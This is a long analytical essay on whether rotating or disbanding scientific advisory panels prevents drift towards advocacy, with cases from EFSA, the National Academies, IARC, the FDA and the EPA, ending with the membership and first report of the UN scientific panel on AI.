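Turnover may explain why the share of members with conflicts of interest fell between 2013 and 2017. About 52% of the members appointed in 2015 had sat on the previous panels. Of these returning members, 59% had conflicts in 2013, the same rate as for all members that year, so EFSA does not seem to have favoured or avoided people with conflicts when it decided whom to keep. If the returning members' ties had not changed by 2017, about 65 of the 110 would still have had conflicts, compared with about 32 of the 101 newcomers, or roughly 32%.

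On that assumption, the newcomers account for the whole improvement. But some returning members' ties may have lapsed. Corporate Europe Observatory also used a simpler method in 2017 and was able to classify fewer of the members. More importantly, EFSA had a three-term limit throughout, so comparing the two counts can't show what the limit achieved.

EFSA's 2012 change to its conflict-of-interest rules had less visible effect. The 2013 count found no clear difference between panels chosen under the old and new rules. Researchers could compare them because EFSA was renewing its panels on two schedules, a practice it later dropped to save money.

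Replacing panel members can change little if the new ones come from the same pool, as the genetically modified organisms panel shows. From 2012 to 2015, 11 of that panel's 19 members had conflicts of interest by Corporate Europe Observatory's definition. The campaign site GMWatch reports that almost half of 16 members appointed more recently help to develop genetically modified or gene-edited plants, and that five have applied for patents on them. The definitions differ, so the figures don't form a trend, but they suggest that new members often have the same professional interests as the old ones, probably because many of the people who understand these plants work on making them.

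EFSA's latest open call for panel members favoured people already on the panels (EFSA, 2024). Sitting members made up 9% of the 1,529 applicants, 18% of the 797 candidates EFSA found suitable, and 51% of the 183 it proposed to appoint. EFSA proposed about 65% of the suitable sitting members, compared with about 14% of the suitable outsiders. The sitting members may have been better qualified, since experience in scientific assessment was worth 40 of the 100 points in the first evaluation.

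Some members can serve for a very long time even if a panel replaces half its members at each renewal. Suppose a panel has five-year terms with no cap on the number of terms, and half its members are reappointed each time, however long they have already served. In the long run, people in their fourth term or later would hold an eighth of the seats, each with more than 15 years' service. A cap affects this small group, and the reappointment rate determines how fast the rest of the panel changes.

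None of this evidence concerns what the panels wrote. To test how turnover affects drift, a researcher would have to compare EFSA's opinions on similar substances before and after a large change of members.

### Does turnover make advice less stable?

One fear is that a panel will keep changing its position as its members change. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2025), in *Membership Turnover and Policy Disagreement at the FOMC*, tested a version of this on the committee that sets American interest rates. In their model, the chair proposes a rate but needs the approval of the median member, who has half the committee on either side. This member changes as voting rights rotate and presidents appoint new people.

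A study of 274 meetings of a committee that sets interest rates estimated the preferences of the chair and the median member, and the gap between them at each meeting. Turnover did not make changes in interest rates more volatile. Disagreement between the chair and the median member made dissents more likely and the committee slower to change its policy.

This is reassuring, but rotation disrupts that committee unusually little. The presidents of most of the regional Federal Reserve banks take turns voting, but they attend and speak at every meeting, so a new voter is seldom new to the discussion. The chair usually stays while the voters change. A scientific panel that replaces its chair and all its members at once would lose much more continuity. The committee can also leave the interest rate unchanged when its members disagree, whereas a panel assessing a new chemical has no earlier opinion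 to fall back on.

### Auditors, company directors and state legislators

An auditor, like a member of a drug panel, judges evidence from a company that wants a favourable answer. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must hand it over to a colleague after five years and stay off it for another five. The theory is that familiarity makes auditors lenient and that a successor will take a fresh look.

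Studies of audit partners give mixed evidence on whether a newcomer's fresh look improves the work. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that Chinese auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. Partners may check their work more carefully when they know someone else will soon see it. In *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found that companies discovered more past errors after a rotation, but new errors were no rarer. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the American audit regulator's data on a large set of listed companies and found no decline in quality as partners served longer and little benefit from replacing them.

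Familiarity should be a greater danger for auditors than for scientific advisers, because the client pays the auditor's firm and deals with the same partner every year, while an adviser sees many companies and answers to a government. If rotation has only a small effect on auditors, it probably has a small effect on a panel's leniency too. Rotation may be more useful to panels as a way to get old work checked. A new panel could reassess a few of its predecessor's opinions, which would also give researchers some of the evidence needed to detect drift.

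Company boards offer the best evidence that service can be either too short or too long. Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that company value and accounting performance rose with directors' average tenure up to roughly a decade, then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay decisions followed the same pattern. They attribute this to directors learning on the job but eventually becoming too close to the managers they supervise.

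Struggling companies may replace their directors more often, which could produce part of this pattern. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at sudden deaths of outside directors, which change a board's average tenure without the company deciding to change it. Share prices reacted better when a death moved the average towards the best level than when it moved the average further away. This makes it more likely that tenure itself matters.

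That pattern of improvement followed by decline applies to panels better than the specific number of years does. Like a director, a scientist on a panel has to learn the job and can become attached to colleagues or past decisions. But a board meets the same managers throughout, and shareholders can see whether the company makes money. The members of a panel on chemicals may never find out whether they were right, so they could learn more slowly than directors or stop learning sooner. The voting records of FDA advisers and central bankers mostly cover too few years of service to show when a scientist's judgment might start to get worse.

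One risk of term limits is that they can shift influence to people outside the body they apply to, as happened in American state legislatures. Twenty-one states adopted legislative term limits in the early 1990s, though some later dropped them. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) used a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states and found that the limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won office, including their ideology. But governors and the executive branch's permanent officials gained influence over legislation, while party leaders and committee chairs lost it.

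The finding about ideology fits the earlier invented example of succession, in which a cap changed the balance of views much less than the choice of successors did. The shift of power is less certain because it rests on a survey of legislators. Legislators and governors also compete openly, while a panel and its staff normally work together. But the same cause applies to panels, because permanent officials still have knowledge that the panel loses when a member leaves.

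### How the secretariat gains

A panel's secretariat has considerable influence even when the members are experienced. Under the 2017 rules, EFSA's staff drafted the minutes and, in consultation with the chair, the agendas. For urgent questions they could prepare a statement themselves, telling the panel's chair but not necessarily consulting its experts. The secretariat of the Commission's committees provides scientific support and checks opinions for completeness, consistency and clarity.

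New members rely more on the staff, particularly to learn how the panel handled earlier cases. If members serve single three-year terms that all end together, only the staff remember the reasoning behind the last report when a new term starts. If the same terms were evenly staggered, a third of the members would always have at least two years' experience. Staggering makes members less dependent on the staff without letting anyone stay longer.

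Rotation also gives the staff more appointments to influence. At EFSA, staff assessed the applications in 2023, and the executive director drew up the list of suitable candidates and proposed the members. This process stops a panel from electing people who agree with it, which critics say ICNIRP does. But if the staff have a preferred view of the science, they can favour candidates who share it at every renewal.

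A panel could then drift even if every member obeys the term limit. The direction would depend on whom the staff work for. Staff at an agency that promotes a technology might steer the panel towards reassurance, while staff whose budget depends on finding hazards might steer it towards alarm. Nobody seems to have measured this on scientific panels, so the argument rests on the evidence from the legislatures and on how much of the drafting the staff already do.

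The appointing authority can gain too, by not replacing members whose terms end. The EPA's Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee (CHPAC) had advised the agency for nearly three decades when its members' terms ended in February 2026. The EPA had asked for nominations the previous August and said it would fill the places by 1 March. *EPA's children's health advisory committee languishes* (Borst, 2026) reported that the committee was still defunct in July. At the end of September, former CHPAC members (2026) wrote to the agency's administrator that no successors had been appointed and that the committee had not met for over a year.

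The EPA did not have to dismiss anybody or justify closing the committee. The EU's current rule guards against such a closure by keeping members in office until the Commission replaces or renews them. A minister could abuse that protection by leaving favoured members in place indefinitely, but a deadline for new appointments would limit the abuse.

### The cost in experts' time

Faster rotation takes more experts away from other work. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, measured what professors give up by serving in Italy, where committees of five professors decide who qualifies for promotion at public universities. Because the government draws members at random from eligible volunteers, they could compare professors who served with similar ones who were not drawn. Their data cover about 10,000 volunteers, of whom some 3,200 served between 2012 and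 2021.

Replacing an average committee member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger improved the selection of candidates by 6% to 7%, measured by the candidates' later citations and careers. The other members also wrote longer reports and became stricter. Effort seemed to rise most when a committee got its first top researcher, which is a reason to spread top researchers across panels.

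But members lost research output equal to about 20% of a normal year's publications over the following three years. In the long run, they also each supervised about 0.4 fewer doctoral graduates. Among researchers with average-sized teams, top researchers lost about 2.2 publications and others about 0.6. Service also made professors slightly less willing to volunteer again, by 1.4 percentage points for those of average productivity and 2.6 for those one standard deviation above average.

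Members of a typical scientific panel may lose fewer publications than the Italian evaluators did. The evaluators' clear losses were in the social sciences and humanities. In science, engineering and medicine, the loss was small and could have been due to chance. Scientists tend to work in larger teams, whose other members may take over some of the work. The Italian evaluators also had an unusually heavy task, judging hundreds of candidates over two years. In an earlier draft, Makany and Zinovyeva estimated the workload at roughly 200 to 300 hours, based on informal conversations with evaluators.

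The study didn't vary how long people served, so it can't show whether two scientists who serve three years each together lose more than one who serves six. Rotation would spread the burden more fairly, but each newcomer has to spend time learning the job.

Sponsors can enlarge the pool of candidates to some extent. EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority* (2019) raised members' pay from €385 to €450 per meeting day and added a paid day of preparation for each one. The next call drew 40% more applicants than the previous one and left 614 suitable candidates in reserve. EFSA had also advertised heavily, so the pay rise may not have caused the increase.

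Short terms can exhaust the supply of experts in a narrow field. A panel of twelve needs 72 scientists over 18 years if each serves a single three-year term, but only 24 if each serves nine years. If only 60 people in the world know the subject well and have no disqualifying ties, the panel with three-year terms will run out of new members after 15 years unless younger scientists enter the field quickly enough. The sponsor would then have to readmit former members, accept people with conflicts of interest, or appoint less expert members, who would rely even more on the staff.

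## Are panels convened for a single question more neutral?

Dissolving a panel after each report is the most extreme form of rotation. It removes the causes of drift that arise only in permanent panels, but not the interests members already have when they join. The neutrality of a single-question panel therefore depends mostly on who picks the members and who checks their work.

### How the National Academies build a committee

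The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private institution that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. About 6,000 unpaid experts a year serve on their projects, many of them on committees that each answer one set of questions. Federal agencies pay for most of the work.

According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, staff and the sponsor first agree on a statement of task, which sets the questions, the cost and the timetable. An internal board must approve it and occasionally turns a study down because the questions are badly framed. After that the sponsor has no control over the study.

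The staff then collect nominations from many sources and propose a list of members, which the president of the National Academy of Sciences provisionally approves. The public has 20 days to comment on the names, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Candidates fill in confidential forms about their finances and past public statements. At the first meeting they discuss one another's conflicts of interest in private, and the Academies may change the membership before confirming it.

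The Academies normally disqualify a candidate who has a conflict of interest, which they define as an interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. They do not disqualify candidates for their opinions, because they expect members to have views and try to balance them. A botanist with a large shareholding in a seed company would have to stay off a committee on modified crops, while one who had written articles praising the crops could join, ideally alongside a sceptic.

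The committee hears outside evidence mostly in open meetings but deliberates in private. Anonymous outside experts then review the draft, and one or two independent monitors decide whether the committee has dealt with the reviewers' comments. The National Academies ask reviewers to check that the committee has kept to its task, avoided advocacy and acknowledged when a recommendation rests mainly on value judgments. That last requirement is close to what Jasanoff wants from advisers. Members can publish a dissent, the sponsor can't ask for changes, and the committee's work ends with its report.

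The main US law on advisory committees does not cover National Academies committees, but the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, which Congress added in 1997, sets separate conditions. An agency can't use the Academies' advice if any federal official managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must also make their best efforts to avoid conflicts of interest, and must publish any they consider unavoidable.

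Each National Academies committee is temporary, but the institution's staff and oversight boards remain, and they consider previous service when they choose members. If they kept choosing from the same circle of experts, the Academies' reports on a subject could drift even though no committee wrote more than one. The Academies also depend on sponsors for their questions. Their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* commits them to refusing projects that look like advocacy or have a foregone conclusion, but it also says they expect their federal work to follow each administration's priorities.

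### A standing board for comparison

The EPA's Science Advisory Board, which Congress required in 1978, has about 45 members. Its selection process is at least as open as the Academies'. Anyone may nominate a candidate, the staff publish a list, and the public has 21 days to comment, according to an EPA notice (2025). But the EPA administrator, who receives the board's advice, also appoints its members, for terms of two or three years.

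Unlike a single-question committee, the standing board can raise a question that its sponsor would rather not ask. The EPA must show the board its proposed standards and regulations along with the science behind them, and the board may comment on whether that science is adequate. An Academies committee that notices a serious problem outside its statement of task is supposed to leave it alone.

In practice, the EPA asks most of the questions its Science Advisory Board answers. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency’s (EPA’s) Science Advisory Board (SAB)* (2025) notes that the board wrote about methods of weighing costs and benefits during the first Trump administration, and about cumulative exposure to pollution and environmental justice under Biden. The topics changed because the EPA asked about different things, though a reader who saw only the reports might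 suspect that the board had drifted. The board also sets up ad hoc panels for particular tasks and reviews their drafts, so a sponsor can combine a permanent panel with temporary ones. But that review requires a sitting board, and as of July 2025 the EPA had not replaced the members it dismissed that year.

### Undisclosed ties on the crops committee

In May 2016 an Academies committee of 20 published a report on genetically engineered crops, in which the Academies stated that the committee had identified no conflicts of interest among its members. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, searched patents, published papers and online biographies and found that six of the 20 had financial ties to the subject. Five had received research money from companies, and five had patents or patent applications. All the ties were to interests that favoured the technology.

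Krimsky and Schwab looked back about three years and counted investments of any size, while the Academies asked about current interests and ignored investments of $10,000 or less. Krimsky and Schwab's stricter rules explain little of the disagreement, because none of the six members was listed for owning shares, and five had patents or company funding while they served on the committee. Only one member's tie, to a company that had supported research she published in 2012, might have been too old for the Academies to count.

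The finding has limits. Universities and research foundations own some of the patents, and Krimsky and Schwab don't show how much the inventors could earn from them. They also didn't test whether the ties affected the report's conclusions. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that opposes genetically engineered crops. Krimsky and Schwab chose a subject on which the Academies had repeatedly faced such complaints, so the rate of six in 20 may not be typical. They cite a 2006 investigation by a public-interest group that found industry ties among nearly one in five members of 21 Academies committees.

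The six members were the committee's only experts in plant breeding, molecular biology, weed science and some other fields, so excluding them would have meant losing that expertise. The law allowed the Academies to keep them by declaring their conflicts unavoidable and disclosing those conflicts publicly, but the Academies did neither. At least one letter from the public had documented some of the ties, but the Academies don't release comments on committee membership. Krimsky and Schwab also doubt that new colleagues will judge each other frankly at a first meeting, and propose that a separate body review members' interests.

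The National Academies (2017) replied that every member had complied with the Academies' policy, and called it "unfair and disingenuous" for critics to substitute their own idea of a conflict of interest. They said the committee had reviewed about 1,000 publications, held three public meetings and 15 webinars, and posted the funding sources of hundreds of the studies it cited. This defends the committee's thoroughness well, but it doesn't explain why company funding and patents on the subject fell outside the policy.

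A month later the Academies agreed to review their conflict-of-interest policy, which they had last updated in 2003, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that in May 2017 the Academies began to print members' conflicts in their reports and extended the rules to staff. The watchdog group POGO (2021) later objected that nine of the 14 members of a committee on a pharmaceutical question had conflicts, seven of them undisclosed.

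The Academies are independent of the government, but they also take money from interested companies and may depend on it. Monsanto, DuPont and Dow, which all sold engineered seeds, had each given them up to $5 million, and a Monsanto representative sat on the board that helped oversee the crops study. In the report, the Academies disclosed the board seat but not the donations.

### Cancer working groups and their own studies

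The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has used temporary panels for longer than most bodies. Since 1972 it has assembled a new working group for each volume of its *Monographs*, which classify chemicals, occupations and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. The categories run from "carcinogenic to humans" to "probably not carcinogenic". They describe whether something can cause cancer at all (hazard), not the size of the risk at the doses people encounter.

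*IARC Monographs* (Pearce, Blair and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Anyone can nominate a substance. IARC's permanent staff choose the substances and pick a new group of up to 30 members for each volume, then publish the members' names and relevant interests so that people can comment. The group reads the published research, meets for more than a week and votes. Staff, observers and invited specialists attend but can't vote.

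Critics complain that some panel members assess their own studies. A scientist who has reported that a solvent causes leukaemia has a professional interest in the panel agreeing. Pearce and colleagues reply that a panel usually assesses several substances, so few members have studied any one of them, and that the other members need someone who can answer technical questions about the research. They know of no evidence that such members promote their own results.

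The practical part of this defence is sound, but the lack of evidence of bias isn't reassuring unless someone has looked for it. A researcher could recount the votes without the members who had published on each substance, as others have done for FDA members with financial ties. IARC is much stricter about money than about past research. *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* describes the tension between inviting the best-qualified experts and keeping the evaluation above suspicion. IARC resolved this by barring people with conflicts of interest from voting, but it still accepts research on the substance as a qualification.

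Pearce and colleagues also argue that the working groups' results don't suggest a strong bias towards finding hazards. Of 970 substances and other agents, the groups had classified 12% as carcinogenic, 7% as probably carcinogenic and 52% as "not classifiable". These figures are weak evidence either way, because nobody knows what the true percentages are. Critics could equally point out that the groups declared only one agent probably not carcinogenic, and that an agent rated "not classifiable" remains under suspicion.

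A better argument is that no working group has ever reversed an earlier group's finding that something is carcinogenic, even when IARC had all of those findings reviewed. If the findings had reflected only the first members' prejudices, new members would probably have overturned some of them. But the staff and the classification rules stayed the same, so the reviews were not completely independent.

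More than 100 scientists, many of whom had served on IARC working groups, signed that defence, which appeared in February 2015. A month later, a working group classified glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. Opponents of each verdict accused the panel or agency behind it of bias. The verdicts differ partly because IARC's groups use published papers and public documents, while regulators also examine unpublished studies that manufacturers submit. Two bodies can therefore disagree without either having become an advocate. The working group also met only once, so the panel's age can't explain its verdict.

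People on the opposite side also blame the process when they dislike a verdict. In *Irregularities in the IARC Working Group Evaluation of Ramazzini Institute Aspartame Studies*, Landrigan, Straif and colleagues (2025) object to how a working group treated an Italian institute's experiments on the sweetener aspartame. All eight signatories advise the institute, and five had signed the 2015 defence of IARC's procedures. The five may be right on both occasions, since a sound procedure can go wrong in a particular case. But the dispute concerns studies by an institute they advise, which is the kind of interest the critics of 2015 had in mind.

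### Five authors for the Energy Department

In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and its limits on emissions depend on that finding. In spring 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, invited five researchers known for disputing mainstream climate science to write a report, officially to "provide clarity and balance". The Energy Department kept this Climate Working Group secret until July, when the EPA proposed to repeal the finding and cited the group's report 22 times.

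The five had accepted on condition that no official would edit their text, and they wrote that the department had kept its word. Wright could still influence the report without editing it, because he had chosen its authors. Emails the department later had to release suggest that the group also knew the report's purpose. In one, an official told the members that the EPA would "wait for this work and include it in its rulemaking". The emails appear in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a statement by one of the two organizations that sued over the report.

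More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal soon after the report came out. The National Academies ran their own study in 2025, and their committee supported the endangerment finding. The committee asked for public comments in advance and considered material from over 200 people and organizations, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. Wright's group had five authors, didn't name its reviewers and took public comments only after publication. Both groups were temporary and considered much the same evidence in the same year, so neither long service nor new research explains why they disagreed.

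The case for Wright's group is that consensus reports can hide reasonable doubts, and a minister may want to hear the doubters argue them forcefully. Such a group can be useful if everyone knows its job is to argue one side. But the department presented it as a source of balance, and five people who share an outlook have nobody to correct them. Sunstein's work on polarization suggests they would tend to become more convinced as they talked.

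The government argued in court that the group had only exchanged facts with officials, which would exempt it from the law on advisory committees. Judge William Young (2025) rejected this argument in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The group had urged policymakers to recognize possible benefits of carbon dioxide and to weigh the costs of climate action, and Young held that this was plainly advice. He wrote that calling the group's report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". But advice isn't necessarily advocacy, and Young did not rule on whether the science was sound.

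In his final judgment on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the group had been subject to the law and that the department and Wright had broken it. But he considered the release of the records a sufficient remedy, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the law, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The ruling came too late for people who had wanted to see those records before the EPA's comment deadline in September 2025. The government disbanded the group that month but kept using its report.

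### The FDA's invited panels

The FDA has also turned to one-off panels, after years of consulting its formal committees less. It sent 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee first, but 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to a Health Affairs study that Public Citizen describes. *No more FDA adcomm votes?* (Brennan, 2023) reports that drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Most of that fall was in meetings with votes on whether to approve a drug for the first time. The decline began well before the second Trump administration, but in 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, made it a goal. He said the agency "would like to get away" from having panels vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

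In July 2025 the FDA held the first of its "expert panels", on whether hormone treatments for menopause should keep their most prominent safety warnings. The commissioner, Marty Makary, had chosen the 12 experts, according to the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. In November the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel.

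*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarizes a paper by Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, who study drug regulation at Harvard. They compared the new panels with formal committees. The invited experts come only once, give short individual talks and, unlike members of a formal committee, are not screened in advance for conflicts of interest. Nobody asked the hormone panel's experts to deliberate together or agree on a recommendation. Daval and Kesselheim think officials seem to have picked many of the speakers for their already known views, and that the FDA is seeking advice after making up its mind.

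Makary called the formal committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted, and very expensive". He is right about length, since their meetings can take up to 18 hours over several days, while the FDA scheduled two hours for an expert panel in February 2026. His complaint about conflicts is much weaker. Few participants in formal committees have needed conflict waivers in recent years, and a panel whose members are not screened in advance is unlikely to have fewer conflicts, except by chance.

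The new format may also avoid the law on advisory committees. In 1993 an appeals court held that the law applies when an agency asks people for advice as a group, not as "a collection of individuals". The FDA says on its website that "individual experts may offer their recommendations" at its panels. Daval and Kesselheim consider this a loophole that a court might close. Genevieve Kanter, who has studied the votes of FDA committee members, thinks the panels are probably unlawful but doubts that anyone has enough at stake to sue.

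Unlike the Climate Working Group, the FDA's panels meet in public, and the agency livestreams them. Viewers can see who speaks, but that doesn't add missing critics to the panel. By using these panels instead of a formal committee, the agency also avoids the risk of a vote against it, which a sponsor has to accept if it really wants to learn something.

### What the convener controls

A single-question panel can't drift from one report to the next, because it writes only one. But whoever convenes such panels can choose all the members each time, without explaining why anyone was left out. A minister who inherits a standing panel with staggered terms must wait for vacancies or defend a dismissal.

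The choice of members can matter more than any bias they acquire while they serve. Suppose 100 scientists are qualified to assess a question, and 10 of them reject the view of the other 90. A random draw of five would consist entirely of dissenters about once in 300,000 attempts, but a minister who knows the scientists' views could easily appoint such a panel.

A convener who dislikes one panel's answer can also convene another. If any fairly chosen panel has a 30% chance of giving the answer a minister wants, three panels have a 66% chance of giving it at least once (1 − 0.7³). The minister can then publish that report and shelve the others, as Nixon shelved the advice of Garwin's temporary group on the supersonic airliner. A duty to publish every report would remove much of the advantage of convening several panels. The Academies must release theirs, except for material the law allows them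 to withhold.

The table compares the safeguards at the five bodies.

| Panel | Who chooses members | Financial conflicts | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies committees | The Academies, not the sponsor | Barred, or published if unavoidable | Anonymous outside reviewers |
| EPA Science Advisory Board | EPA administrator | Confidential forms that the EPA reviews | The full board reviews its panels' drafts |
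| IARC working groups | IARC staff | Published; people with conflicts can't vote | Outside observers attend the meeting |
| Climate Working Group | Energy secretary | No public process | Federal employees, unnamed at the time |
| FDA expert panels | FDA | No advance screening | No joint conclusion to check |

Of these safeguards, an independent convener most clearly distinguishes the good cases from the bad. Wright and Makary each chose people who would give the kind of advice he wanted, while a federal agency that pays for an Academies study can't choose the committee. The agency still helps write the question, so the Academies' power to refuse a badly framed study matters.

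Open nomination is weaker by itself. The EPA invites nominations and comments for its standing board, but the administrator can ignore them. When people warned the Academies about the ties of crops committee members, the Academies neither disclosed the ties nor made a public record of the warnings. Comments on nominees would have more influence if the convener had to publish and answer them.

Outside review tests a panel's argument rather than its membership, and it did not expose the undisclosed ties on the crops committee. But reviewers independent of the energy secretary could have raised the 85 scientists' objections before the EPA relied on the report, and the authors would have had to answer them. Reviewers can do this only if someone other than the sponsor picks them and decides whether the authors' answers are good enough.

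## How are the panels on AI risk built, and have they begun to advocate?

The main international bodies that assess AI risk published nothing before May 2024, so nobody can yet compare their early work with work from years later to see whether they have drifted. Recording their starting position is still useful, because whether any recommendations in a 2032 report count as drift will depend partly on how many the first report contained.

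### Forty members on one three-year term

The United Nations created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which they present at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments. They may also issue shorter briefs on particular themes. The panel may not cover military uses of AI.

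More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to its *FAQ*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations record of the vote. Governments approved the panel's members but, unlike the IPCC's member governments, they don't approve the text of its reports.

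The resolution has no rules on reappointment, staggered terms, or when a member with a conflict of interest must stay out of a discussion. Because all terms end on the same day, the General Assembly could replace the whole panel in 2029 or reappoint all 40 members. In 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. The panel will probably have published two annual reports by then.

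That review could affect what members write. Members who want the panel to continue have a reason to make its subject seem urgent, as Merton's theory would suggest, but also a reason not to offend the governments that vote on its future. Those who hope for a second term face the same mixed incentives. The panel's design does not determine which incentive will be stronger.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the panel's rules are so thin because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles. They adopted a vague resolution instead and left the panel's leaders to work out its procedures. Developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

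Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own staff. According to Oweke, they were unwilling to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. In practice the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates a secretariat that includes people from other UN bodies. Three staff from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the panel's first report. They answered to the panel on its content, which gives the members some protection against staff influence. But the 40 members have other jobs and meet mostly online, so they are likely to rely heavily on whoever writes the draft.

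### Who the members are and who pays

Four of the panel's 40 members work for large American technology companies. The panel's web page *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. It also lists a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops AI models, and the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now runs a Chinese research laboratory. The resolution allows no more than two members with the same affiliation but doesn't limit the industry's total share, so 20 companies with two employees each could fill the panel.

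Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish them. A member who works for Google DeepMind has an obvious stake in what the panel writes about Google's models, but a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's grant may have a similar stake that readers can't see.

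The panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A tie to a company's funder is more remote than a job at the company, and does not show that anyone changed a finding. Publishing each member's declaration of interests would make such allegations much easier to judge.

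The members elected two co-chairs who were already well known for campaigning. Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He is a leading voice warning that AI could escape human control. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls this "existential risk advocacy". Maria Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, and the panel's website describes her as an advocate for press freedom and human rights. Both held these views before they joined, so if they continue campaigning, that will not show that serving on the panel changed them.

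### What the first report finds and what it recommends

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) describes the report's contents as "a broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point.

Much of the text is assessment. On jobs, for example, the panel cites an American study in which employment fell by about 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It concludes that current research gives no clear answer. On biological weapons, it writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. It also compares four ways of releasing an AI model, from keeping it secret to developing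 it in the open. The more open the release, the more control outsiders gain and the less the developer can do about misuse. The panel doesn't say which to choose, so in Pielke's terms it acts here as an honest broker.

In other passages, the panel makes recommendations. It writes that the rise of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, "demands action". It also writes that "the most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the systems that target and amplify it. The first statement leaves the choice of policy open. The second goes further by ranking one kind of regulation above the alternatives without showing what each would cost or achieve.

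The clearest recommendation concerns children. The panel writes that banning minors from generative AI would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health care and would not protect adults. It says "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. In two sentences it rejects one policy and backs another, without citing a study or comparing their effects. The advice may well be sensible, but a government considering a ban would learn little from it about what a ban would gain or lose.

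The panel also has an interest in one of the options it favours, because it is a UN body and reports to a UN forum. It describes existing forums for discussion between AI developers, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting that discussion continuously. The wording is cautious, and the panel presents the platform as an addition to the other forums rather than a replacement. Even so, this is the mild kind of self-interest that Stigler's argument would predict from like-minded people at any institution.

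This evidence shows only where the panel started. Its first report is mostly assessment, with occasional recommendations that barely fit the description "non-prescriptive". If later reports contain about as many, critics will have grounds to say that the panel exceeds its mandate, but not that it has drifted.

### Two assessments with one chair

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition at least seven times and lists it twice in its bibliography, as entries 10 and 21. The panel cites it for the claim that assurance about AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, and for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. The UN made this dilemma a central theme when it publicized the panel's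 report.

The practice resembles that of the IPCC's mitigation authors, who assess a literature they have largely written. It is hard to avoid when a field has few broad reviews, and the bibliography has 386 entries in all. But a minister who sees two international bodies agree about the evidence dilemma might mistake this for independent confirmation. One person chairs both bodies, and one report cites the other.

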